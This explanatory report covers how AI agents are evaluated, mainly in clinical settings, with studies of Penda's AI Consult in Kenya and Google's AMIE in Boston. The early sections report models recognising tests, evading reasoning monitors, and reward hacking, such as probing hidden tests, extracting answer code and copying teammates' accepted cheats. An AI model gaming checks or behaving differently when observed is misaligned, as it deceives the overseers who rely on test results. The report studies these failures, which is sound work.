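Even a well-chosen set of tasks can mislead if the agent behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call signs of such recognition evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed it. Newer models show more. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with its latest models on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

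Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without writing so in its reasoning, so a count of visible signs gives only a minimum. He concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, one should assume future Astra models will always recognise when they are being tested. That goes further than the published comparison, but it is a sensible assumption for test designers.

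An agent's awareness that it is being tested matters to an evaluator if it changes what the agent does. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving two Claude models a task built to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

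Such a difference could distort a laboratory result. Suppose an agent cheats in 34% of cases when it takes the work to be real and in 7% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the laboratory will measure a cheating rate of about 20%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to about 10%, although the rate in real use is still 34%. The developer could easily mistake this fall for an improvement in the agent's conduct.

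Laboratory tests still provide evidence, but finding a failure is more informative than finding none. In a September note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An agent's ability to recognise a test probably distorts results less for plain skill than for honesty or rule-following, since an agent that can't read a scan will fail whether or not it recognises the test. Silent testing on live cases should also help, because they contain fewer clues that the agent is being tested.

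### Exploiting the scoring rule

The shortcuts in peralice's test are an example of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task the rule is meant to measure. Reward hacking can also distort measurements of time horizons. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how its staff treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

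*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (an agent is one session of a model, counted once per round). Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade workarounds, such as code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

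Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents had already cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

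The 94% is for one model, and models differed widely. In a later experiment, gpt-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheat and in 86% when it contained one. gpt-5.6-terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's own unfinished benchmark, so this result may not extend to other settings.

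Vaid considers two explanations for the spread: an accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may supply a method that works. There is evidence for both. When agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, even though they saw the same code. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

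The habit carried over only partly to new problems. When the same agent moved to a second problem with an empty record, it cheated 70% of the time if it had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

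These percentages won't carry over to ordinary work, because every task was a programming problem and agents could not pass honestly, which gave them an unusually strong temptation to cheat. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. If a hospital's billing agents can all read a file of approved claims, and one agent gets a claim through the automatic check by inventing a value for a required field, the others could copy it. Testing each agent alone would miss this. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

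### Does the layered framework predict anything?

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a general way to find out whether failures like these come from the model or from its circumstances. It sorts the causes of behaviour into two layers. The foundational layer, which makes behaviour possible, consists of the model's architecture, memory, attention and internal representations. The modulation layer, which shapes how behaviour is expressed, consists of the agent's role, objectives and resources, its interaction with other agents, and the rules of the institution around it.

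An evaluator can diagnose a problem by varying the agent's prompt, role, objectives and rules. If the behaviour persists, its source is probably foundational, and the model itself may need repair. If the behaviour changes, its source is probably in the modulation layer, where new instructions or safeguards can work.

Zhang and colleagues report no experiment, but Vaid's results allow a rough test of their framework. The same model's cheating rate rose from 7% to 94% when only its surroundings changed. Under the framework's rule, that points to the modulation layer and implies that changing the shared record should reduce cheating, which it did. However, Vaid could not have used the framework to predict that an accepted cheat would spread, or that Claude Opus 5.5 would not copy it. If cheating had stayed at 7%, the framework would have classed it as foundational just as easily.

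The Fable results show a more practical weakness in Zhang and colleagues' rule. Adding one line to the prompt nearly eliminated Fable 5.2's cheating, so the rule places the source in the modulation layer. A developer might then add the line to every prompt and consider the problem solved, but the model may have learned to avoid cheating only in some situations. Zhang and colleagues warn against such superficial compliance, yet their rule gives no way to distinguish it from a real fix. The layers also overlap. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, appears under memory in the foundational layer, while context length appears under resources in the modulation layer. The longer lists that reduced accuracy in Zhao's experiments could go in either layer.

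The framework does make one prediction, that if a failure persists across prompts and roles, safeguards will do little against it. Someone could refute this by finding such a failure and removing it with a new approval rule. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to make their diagnosis operational, so for now the framework mostly classifies failures. It is still a decent checklist for a firm that is about to replace its model when the fault may lie in the instructions. Ord's formula explains much less, but it gave definite numbers, so the data could show where they were wrong.

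Neither kind of theory can identify the failures that matter in a given trade. In METR's curve and Ord's formula, a task is either passed or failed, and someone else has to decide what counts as a pass. The line between a shortcut and a cheat also depends on local practice. Copying yesterday's text into today's clinical note may be acceptable if the patient's condition hasn't changed but dangerous if it has. A task's length doesn't show how much harm a failure would do, either. Entering a drug dose takes a nurse perhaps five seconds, so Ord's formula gives an agent with a one-hour half-life a 99.9% chance of getting it right. That is about ten wrong doses in 10,000, and only someone who knows the drug can say whether they would cause a mild headache or a death.

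## An advice system in Kenyan clinics: better notes, no measurable change in patients' outcomes

AI Consult advises clinicians at Penda Health, a private social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It automatically reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and raises an alert when it finds a possible mistake. It can't take actions such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or referring a patient, and the clinician may ignore its advice, which puts it at level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale. Researchers have evaluated it three times, first for the quality of its advice, then for its effect on clinicians' errors and finally for its effect on patients.

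Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a year's internship. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### How the tool works

In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to request advice by pressing a button in the record system and choosing one of several kinds. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that officers often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. They warned that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool that gives advice only on request.

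Version 2, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own procedures and sample responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested step. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer may open, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The alert flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

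Penda's staff had to decide when the tool should interrupt clinicians, and for what. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design that checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert, but relaxed the rule on incomplete histories because few officers could have met it in a normal working day. It also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

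### The 2024 review: how good was the advice?

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers still had version 1 of the system. Thirty Kenyan doctors attended a half-day workshop and passed a test on 30 sample records. They then compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

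The doctors judged 99% of the advice consistent with local guidelines and found invented or clinically wrong content in 3.4%. Some of these errors came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition", and it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

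The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and considered 37 of them major safety concerns. Unsuitable drugs were the most common problem. Officers adopted this advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so it reached the final record in 67. Penda's follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. The advice led to no change in the notes in 917 visits (62%). In 362 of all the visits, the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

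Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Part of this difference probably comes from how the team counted. When they rechecked the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who changes nothing is counted as following such advice, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. Since most officers changed nothing, harmful endorsements would have reached the final record more often even if no officer preferred bad advice.

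The review had no comparison arm, and officers may have used the tool more on difficult cases. It also covered only the longest form of advice. According to Obong'o and colleagues, officers chose only that form in 9% to 13% of the visits in which they used the tool during those months.

### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits. (Their tables list 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, or 39,579 in all. OpenAI gives 20,859 for the first group, which would produce the headline total, so someone probably transposed two digits.) For the other half of the clinicians, the tool ran silently and logged alerts that nobody saw, so the researchers could compare how many problems each group left unresolved. This also meant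 that no clinician saw the several red alerts logged during a visit by a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who later died.

To count errors, the researchers sent notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. Guided by worked examples, they rated the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

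In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in investigations. Korom and colleagues report that avoiding one diagnostic error took 18.1 visits with the tool, and avoiding one treatment error took 13.9. These figures imply that about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error without the tool and 29% with it, while treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it.

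The 13% reduction in treatment errors was the combined effect of the software and a management campaign. In February, before Penda began coaching, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily have been chance. At first, clinicians in both groups left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, although only the group with the tool could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% without it.

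OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, and both organisations had an interest in the result. The physicians were blinded, so they could hardly have favoured the tool deliberately, but members of the study team wrote the examples that defined an error.

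A more basic problem is that the physicians judged care from the notes alone. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A reader can't tell whether a clinician failed to ask a question or failed to write down the answer, so fuller notes can lower the error count without any change in care. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the same kind of notes, they found reductions in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%, larger than the physicians found. Because a language model had also guided the clinicians as they wrote, Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people work towards it.

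Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not answer. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group did not feel better, which is not a significant difference. The share of patients who seek care elsewhere could be a misleading measure of a clinic's quality, because patients who received unsuitable drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%).

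### The 2026 trial

Neither study could establish whether patients did better. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored a randomised trial to find out, with money from the Gates Foundation. According to the trial plan, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the main question was whether fewer patients would return with unresolved problems or need emergency care. The results appeared in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

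The trial included 103 clinical officers, of whom 52 received the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. From April to July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or experienced a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group. A third settled any disagreement they could not resolve through discussion.

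This was a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups of patients rather than individual patients, as most trials do. Each cluster was one officer and all the patients that officer saw. The researchers chose this design because what officers learned from the tool could also affect how they treated patients assigned to go without it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes.

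The disadvantage is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional patient provides less new information. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the results of patients in the same cluster. The planners assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Even with a correlation this small, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 in a trial that randomised patients individually.

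Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure, meaning failures divided by non-failures, were about 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it, which slightly favours the control group. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

### Why the adjusted and raw results differ

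The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Pipeline had 585 control patients and 90 with the tool, Kawangware had 24 control patients and 329 with the tool, and Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic in 2025, but the trial's published methods include no mention of such balancing. If failures are more common at some clinics, or with some officers, an uneven spread can reverse the overall comparison.

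In the invented figures below, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics, but most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic where failures are common.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 8 failures in 800 patients (1.0%) | 3 in 400 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B | 8 in 200 (4.0%) | 18 in 600 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 16 in 1,000 (1.6%) | 21 in 1,000 (2.1%) |

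The trial's statistical model lets each clinic and each officer have a different underlying failure rate. This removes much of the distortion and stops a few officers with unusually many failures from dominating the result. The adjusted ratio, which comes from the trial's main analysis, is therefore the better estimate.

The result is still not evidence that the tool works, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

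Public accounts of the trial gave different figures for treatment failures. NPR reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Both are correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge the other.

### Better notes, similar decisions

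The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, 1.71 times for their treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of their notes. All three differences were statistically significant.

The panel then examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). That is close to the 805 cases in which officers did not follow the advice fully, so the panel probably considered much of the partial adherence a mistake too.

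Specific decisions changed much less than the ratings. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also found no difference in incorrect malaria prescriptions or in the diagnosis of malnutrition, though these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

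*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether better notes mean better care, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians rated a sample of the plans from the written notes alone.

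The academic physicians preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had met the patients found little or no improvement. A reviewer who has only the notes can check whether the treatment fits the recorded symptoms, but can't know about a symptom the health worker missed. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more disease.

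The Nigerian result means that the panel's ratings of notes in Kenya are weak evidence of better care, especially as the prescribing and diagnosis figures hardly changed. It doesn't show that AI Consult improves only the paperwork, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than physicians and did not treat the patients in the study, and the tool was different.

### Why patients did not measurably benefit

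Low statistical power is enough to explain the lack of a significant result. Power was low because the researchers sized the trial for the very large effect they hoped for, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, and it could not reliably detect a smaller one. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly what their sample-size calculation assumed, although they write that failures were rarer than they had expected.

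The 2025 study, whose results came out after the trial had started, suggests a more realistic target. Suppose that every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and that the tool prevented 13% of them. Failures would then fall from 2% to 1.74%. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group, multiplied by the design effect, is

n = 1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

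where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 64,000 patients per group, or 128,000 in all. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000. Many failures have causes other than a clinician's error, so even that may be too few.

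There were also few failures to prevent. Six in ten patients had a feverish or infectious illness, and many such illnesses clear up without treatment. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, told the University of Birmingham that better clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. The 2025 figures support this, since most treatment errors evidently did not keep patients ill for long. Physicians found such errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, but only about 4% of the patients reached by phone still felt unwell eight days later.

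The effect was probably also smaller because officers ignored some of the advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and officers fully followed fewer than one red alert in five. But following more of the advice would help only if it led to better decisions. In Nigeria, the model's recommendations were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers there followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The panel in Kenya rated AI Consult's advice much more highly, but it was judging whether the advice was safe and appropriate, which is a lower standard than whether it was likely to change what happens to the patient.

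A 14-day follow-up can miss slower benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The benefit of such a diagnosis may take years to appear. For high blood pressure, though, a longer follow-up would probably not have shown a benefit, since clinicians using the tool neither diagnosed more patients nor started treatment more often.

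AI Consult probably has a small benefit or none over two weeks in these clinics, and the improvement in notes probably overstates the improvement in care. Hospitalisation or death occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the numbers are too small to rule out rare harm from an occasional serious error. These results apply to GPT-4o, which was already an old model when they appeared.

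### What experts supplied and what general tests would add

The trial needed clinical expertise to have a usable outcome. A simple count of return visits would have included a patient who recovered from a cough and came back with a sprained ankle, so the panel had to decide whether each event was related to the original complaint and whether it counted as a failure. The definition of failure was imperfect because it combined harm to patients, such as death, with errors by clinicians, such as an inappropriate prescription. But the physicians who applied it had 10 to 16 years of experience in Kenya and knew what care clinics there could be expected to provide.

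General tests could have examined the tool's behaviour more closely. One clinician complained in the 2025 survey that it "keeps on changing the approach of management". None of the three evaluations had consistency as a main outcome, although Rabanser and colleagues' method would be easy to apply. Penda could run the notes from 2,000 past visits through the tool five times each and count how often the alert's colour changed, which would cost about $400 at 4 cents a visit. Penda could also rewrite the notes with different abbreviations to find out whether a misreading like that of "FGC" can turn a red alert green.

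The colours also work as a rough statement of confidence, and Korom and colleagues collected the data needed to check them. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For investigations, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%. A red alert was therefore a useful warning of treatment errors, but the colours were almost no help in predicting errors in investigations.

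## A diagnostic agent in a Boston practice: from actors to patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks directly to patients, whereas the Kenyan system advises clinicians. AMIE asks about symptoms in a text chat, then gives the patient a ranked list of conditions that might explain them, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Both systems only give advice (level A1), but patients are less likely than clinicians to notice when the advice is wrong.

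### Tests with actors

Google first tested AMIE the way medical schools examine students, with actors playing patients from a script and examiners grading each consultation. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* used 159 cases to compare AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, all working by text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it did better on 30 of the 32 measures that specialist physicians rated and 25 of the 26 that the actors rated. Text chat favoured AMIE, since physicians seldom consult that way.

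A later version managed illnesses over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared it with 21 physicians on 100 scripted cases. Specialists judged its reasoning no worse than the physicians' and its plans more precise.

Actors stick to the problem in the script, but real patients may not. When Google later tested AMIE in a clinic, two patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for. Real patients also differ in how well they type, how anxious they are and how much they know about medicine. The clinic patients trusted AMIE less than the actors had, who were not disclosing their own medical histories. Fewer than half of the patients thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential.

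### The Boston study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care visit, which at this practice means a prompt appointment for a new problem that isn't an emergency. AMIE first ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no extra medical training. After 50 chats the team switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow, so the results combine two different agents, though the team expected little loss of quality.

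A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The chat caused the patient significant emotional distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

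Afterwards the supervising physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The practice then sent the transcript and an automatic summary to the clinician who would see the patient. AMIE also proposed tests, treatment and follow-up in a management plan, but the researchers did not show this plan to the patient or the clinician. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and agreed on the most reasonable final diagnosis.

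### No safety stops

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats, but they made remarks to three patients. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The version that *The Lancet* published in October 2026 has a higher count. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one chat, and clinical information was added in five. A doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

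A hundred chats are too few to show that stops would be rare. If 3% of chats needed a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would still be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the result is compatible with a rate that high. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

A count of stops is also a coarse measure of safety. Supervisors could leave small errors for the conversation afterwards, and a dangerous statement is easier to notice than an omission. Expert review of an agent's written output can find problems that did not lead to a stop.

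For comparison, Google Research's *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, published in *Nature*, describes a system that interprets data from wearable devices alongside other health information. One part analyses the data, another supplies medical knowledge and a third acts as a coach. The paper reports that clinicians rated the medical part's summaries of health data as significantly more relevant and useful than those of the underlying model. Yet Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports safety gaps in 17% of summaries. Clinicians can prefer one summary to another even if both leave out something important, so safety needs to be checked separately from usefulness.

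The 17% is not a rate of harm to patients. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes the work on the health agent as retrospective, and a gap could be anything from a missing caution to a missed emergency. Still, the figure suggests that it would have been useful in Boston to check the summaries AMIE wrote for clinicians, since a busy clinician might read only the summary. The evaluators there graded AMIE's conversations, diagnoses and plans, but not its summaries.

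### How accurate were the diagnoses?

Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to their appointment. Although AMIE could neither examine the patients nor read their medical records, its list included the final diagnosis in 88 of these cases (90%), counting up to seven suggestions and accepting very close matches. The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and its first suggestion in 55 (56%).

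The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE, however. In 52 cases it rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the practice had sent the treating clinicians AMIE's list. If a clinician adopted one of AMIE's suggestions and wrote it in the record, that suggestion could later count as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant. The two physicians who scored AMIE's lists against the final diagnoses were leading members of the study team, and one had a Google affiliation.

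### Comparison with the clinicians

Eight internists compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians, and three of them rated each case. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference.

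The researchers tried to hide the source of each plan. They cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to put the plans into a common format. The internists still guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. Cutting the lists also removed a real difference, since AMIE's were usually longer. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but also a frightening one.

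The study did not compare AMIE with unaided physicians, because the clinicians could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. Not all of the clinicians were fully trained physicians, since 26 of the 100 appointments were with residents, who are still in training, and 12 were with nurse practitioners.

### Why practicality and cost need local knowledge

Starting with an MRI scan for knee pain may be medically sound, but a clinician at the practice might know that the patient's insurer pays for a scan only after physiotherapy, that the patient had one last year, or that a two-minute examination would make it unnecessary. A scripted case can easily omit these details, and an examiner who has only the script then has no reason to mark the plan down. Most of the internists in Boston worked at the same hospital as the clinicians, so they were well placed to notice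 such problems.

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) suggests that the clinicians did better because they could use the record and the physical examination and knew the clinic. By contrast, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* found no area in which physicians outperformed AMIE when the patients were actors. The two studies used different versions of AMIE, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is also unclear how much of the gap in Boston arose because AMIE lacked facts about the patient and how much because it lacked knowledge of the clinic. Researchers could test this by giving AMIE the records. If its plans were still less practical, the lack of knowledge about the clinic would be the more likely explanation.

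### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A test for a difference can come out non-significant because two things are equally good or because the study is too small to tell them apart. Suppose evaluators judge 95 of 100 clinicians' plans safe, and 90 of 100 plans that an agent wrote for a separate group of patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

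where p₁ is the agent's share of safe plans, p₂ is the clinicians' share and n is the number of plans in each group. The interval runs from about −12 to +2 percentage points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes the possibility that the agent writes 12 more unsafe plans per 100 patients.

To establish equivalence, researchers choose a margin, δ, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The whole confidence interval must lie between −δ and +δ. Non-inferiority means that the agent is not worse by more than the margin, so only the lower end of the interval has to be above −δ. Choosing the margin requires clinical judgement. Two extra unsafe plans per 100 might be tolerable if the usual error is an unnecessary blood test, but not if it is a missed heart attack.

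A study would need about 1,900 plans per group for an 80% chance of establishing non-inferiority, assuming a margin of two percentage points and that 95% of plans are safe in both groups. Rating two plans for the same patient, as the Boston team did, can reduce that number, but is unlikely to reduce it to 98. Brodeur and colleagues set no margin and describe the overall quality as "similar", which fairly describes the ratings. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam write that the evaluators rated AMIE and the clinicians "on par", which readers could easily mistake for a finding of equivalence. The disease-management study did test for non-inferiority, but it used actors instead of real patients.

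The Boston p-values are even weaker evidence of equality than they appear. Because the researchers compared five ratings, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by five, capping the result at 1. This reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. If the published 0.1 for appropriateness includes the correction, as the 1.0 for safety suggests, the uncorrected value was about 0.02, which would have been significant on its own.

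### Who took part

The 100 completed chats correspond to about 7% of the practice's 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. Participants had to be existing patients with a single complaint and English as their primary language. They also needed a computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. Older people were also underrepresented. More than half of the practice's urgent-care visits were by people over 60, while at least half of the participants were under 50.

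These restrictions were reasonable for a first test, but they probably made the task easier for AMIE. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. No patient needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise one who did. The participants also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more cooperative.

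AMIE's effects are also hard to determine without a comparison arm. Clinicians found its output helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it and completed a survey. But there were 98 visits in all, and for 16 of the others clinicians reported having had no chance to read the output. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but they completed the follow-up survey after talking to the supervising physician, who may have reassured them. A randomised trial, like the one in Kenya, could have separated such effects from the agent's.

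### What could come next

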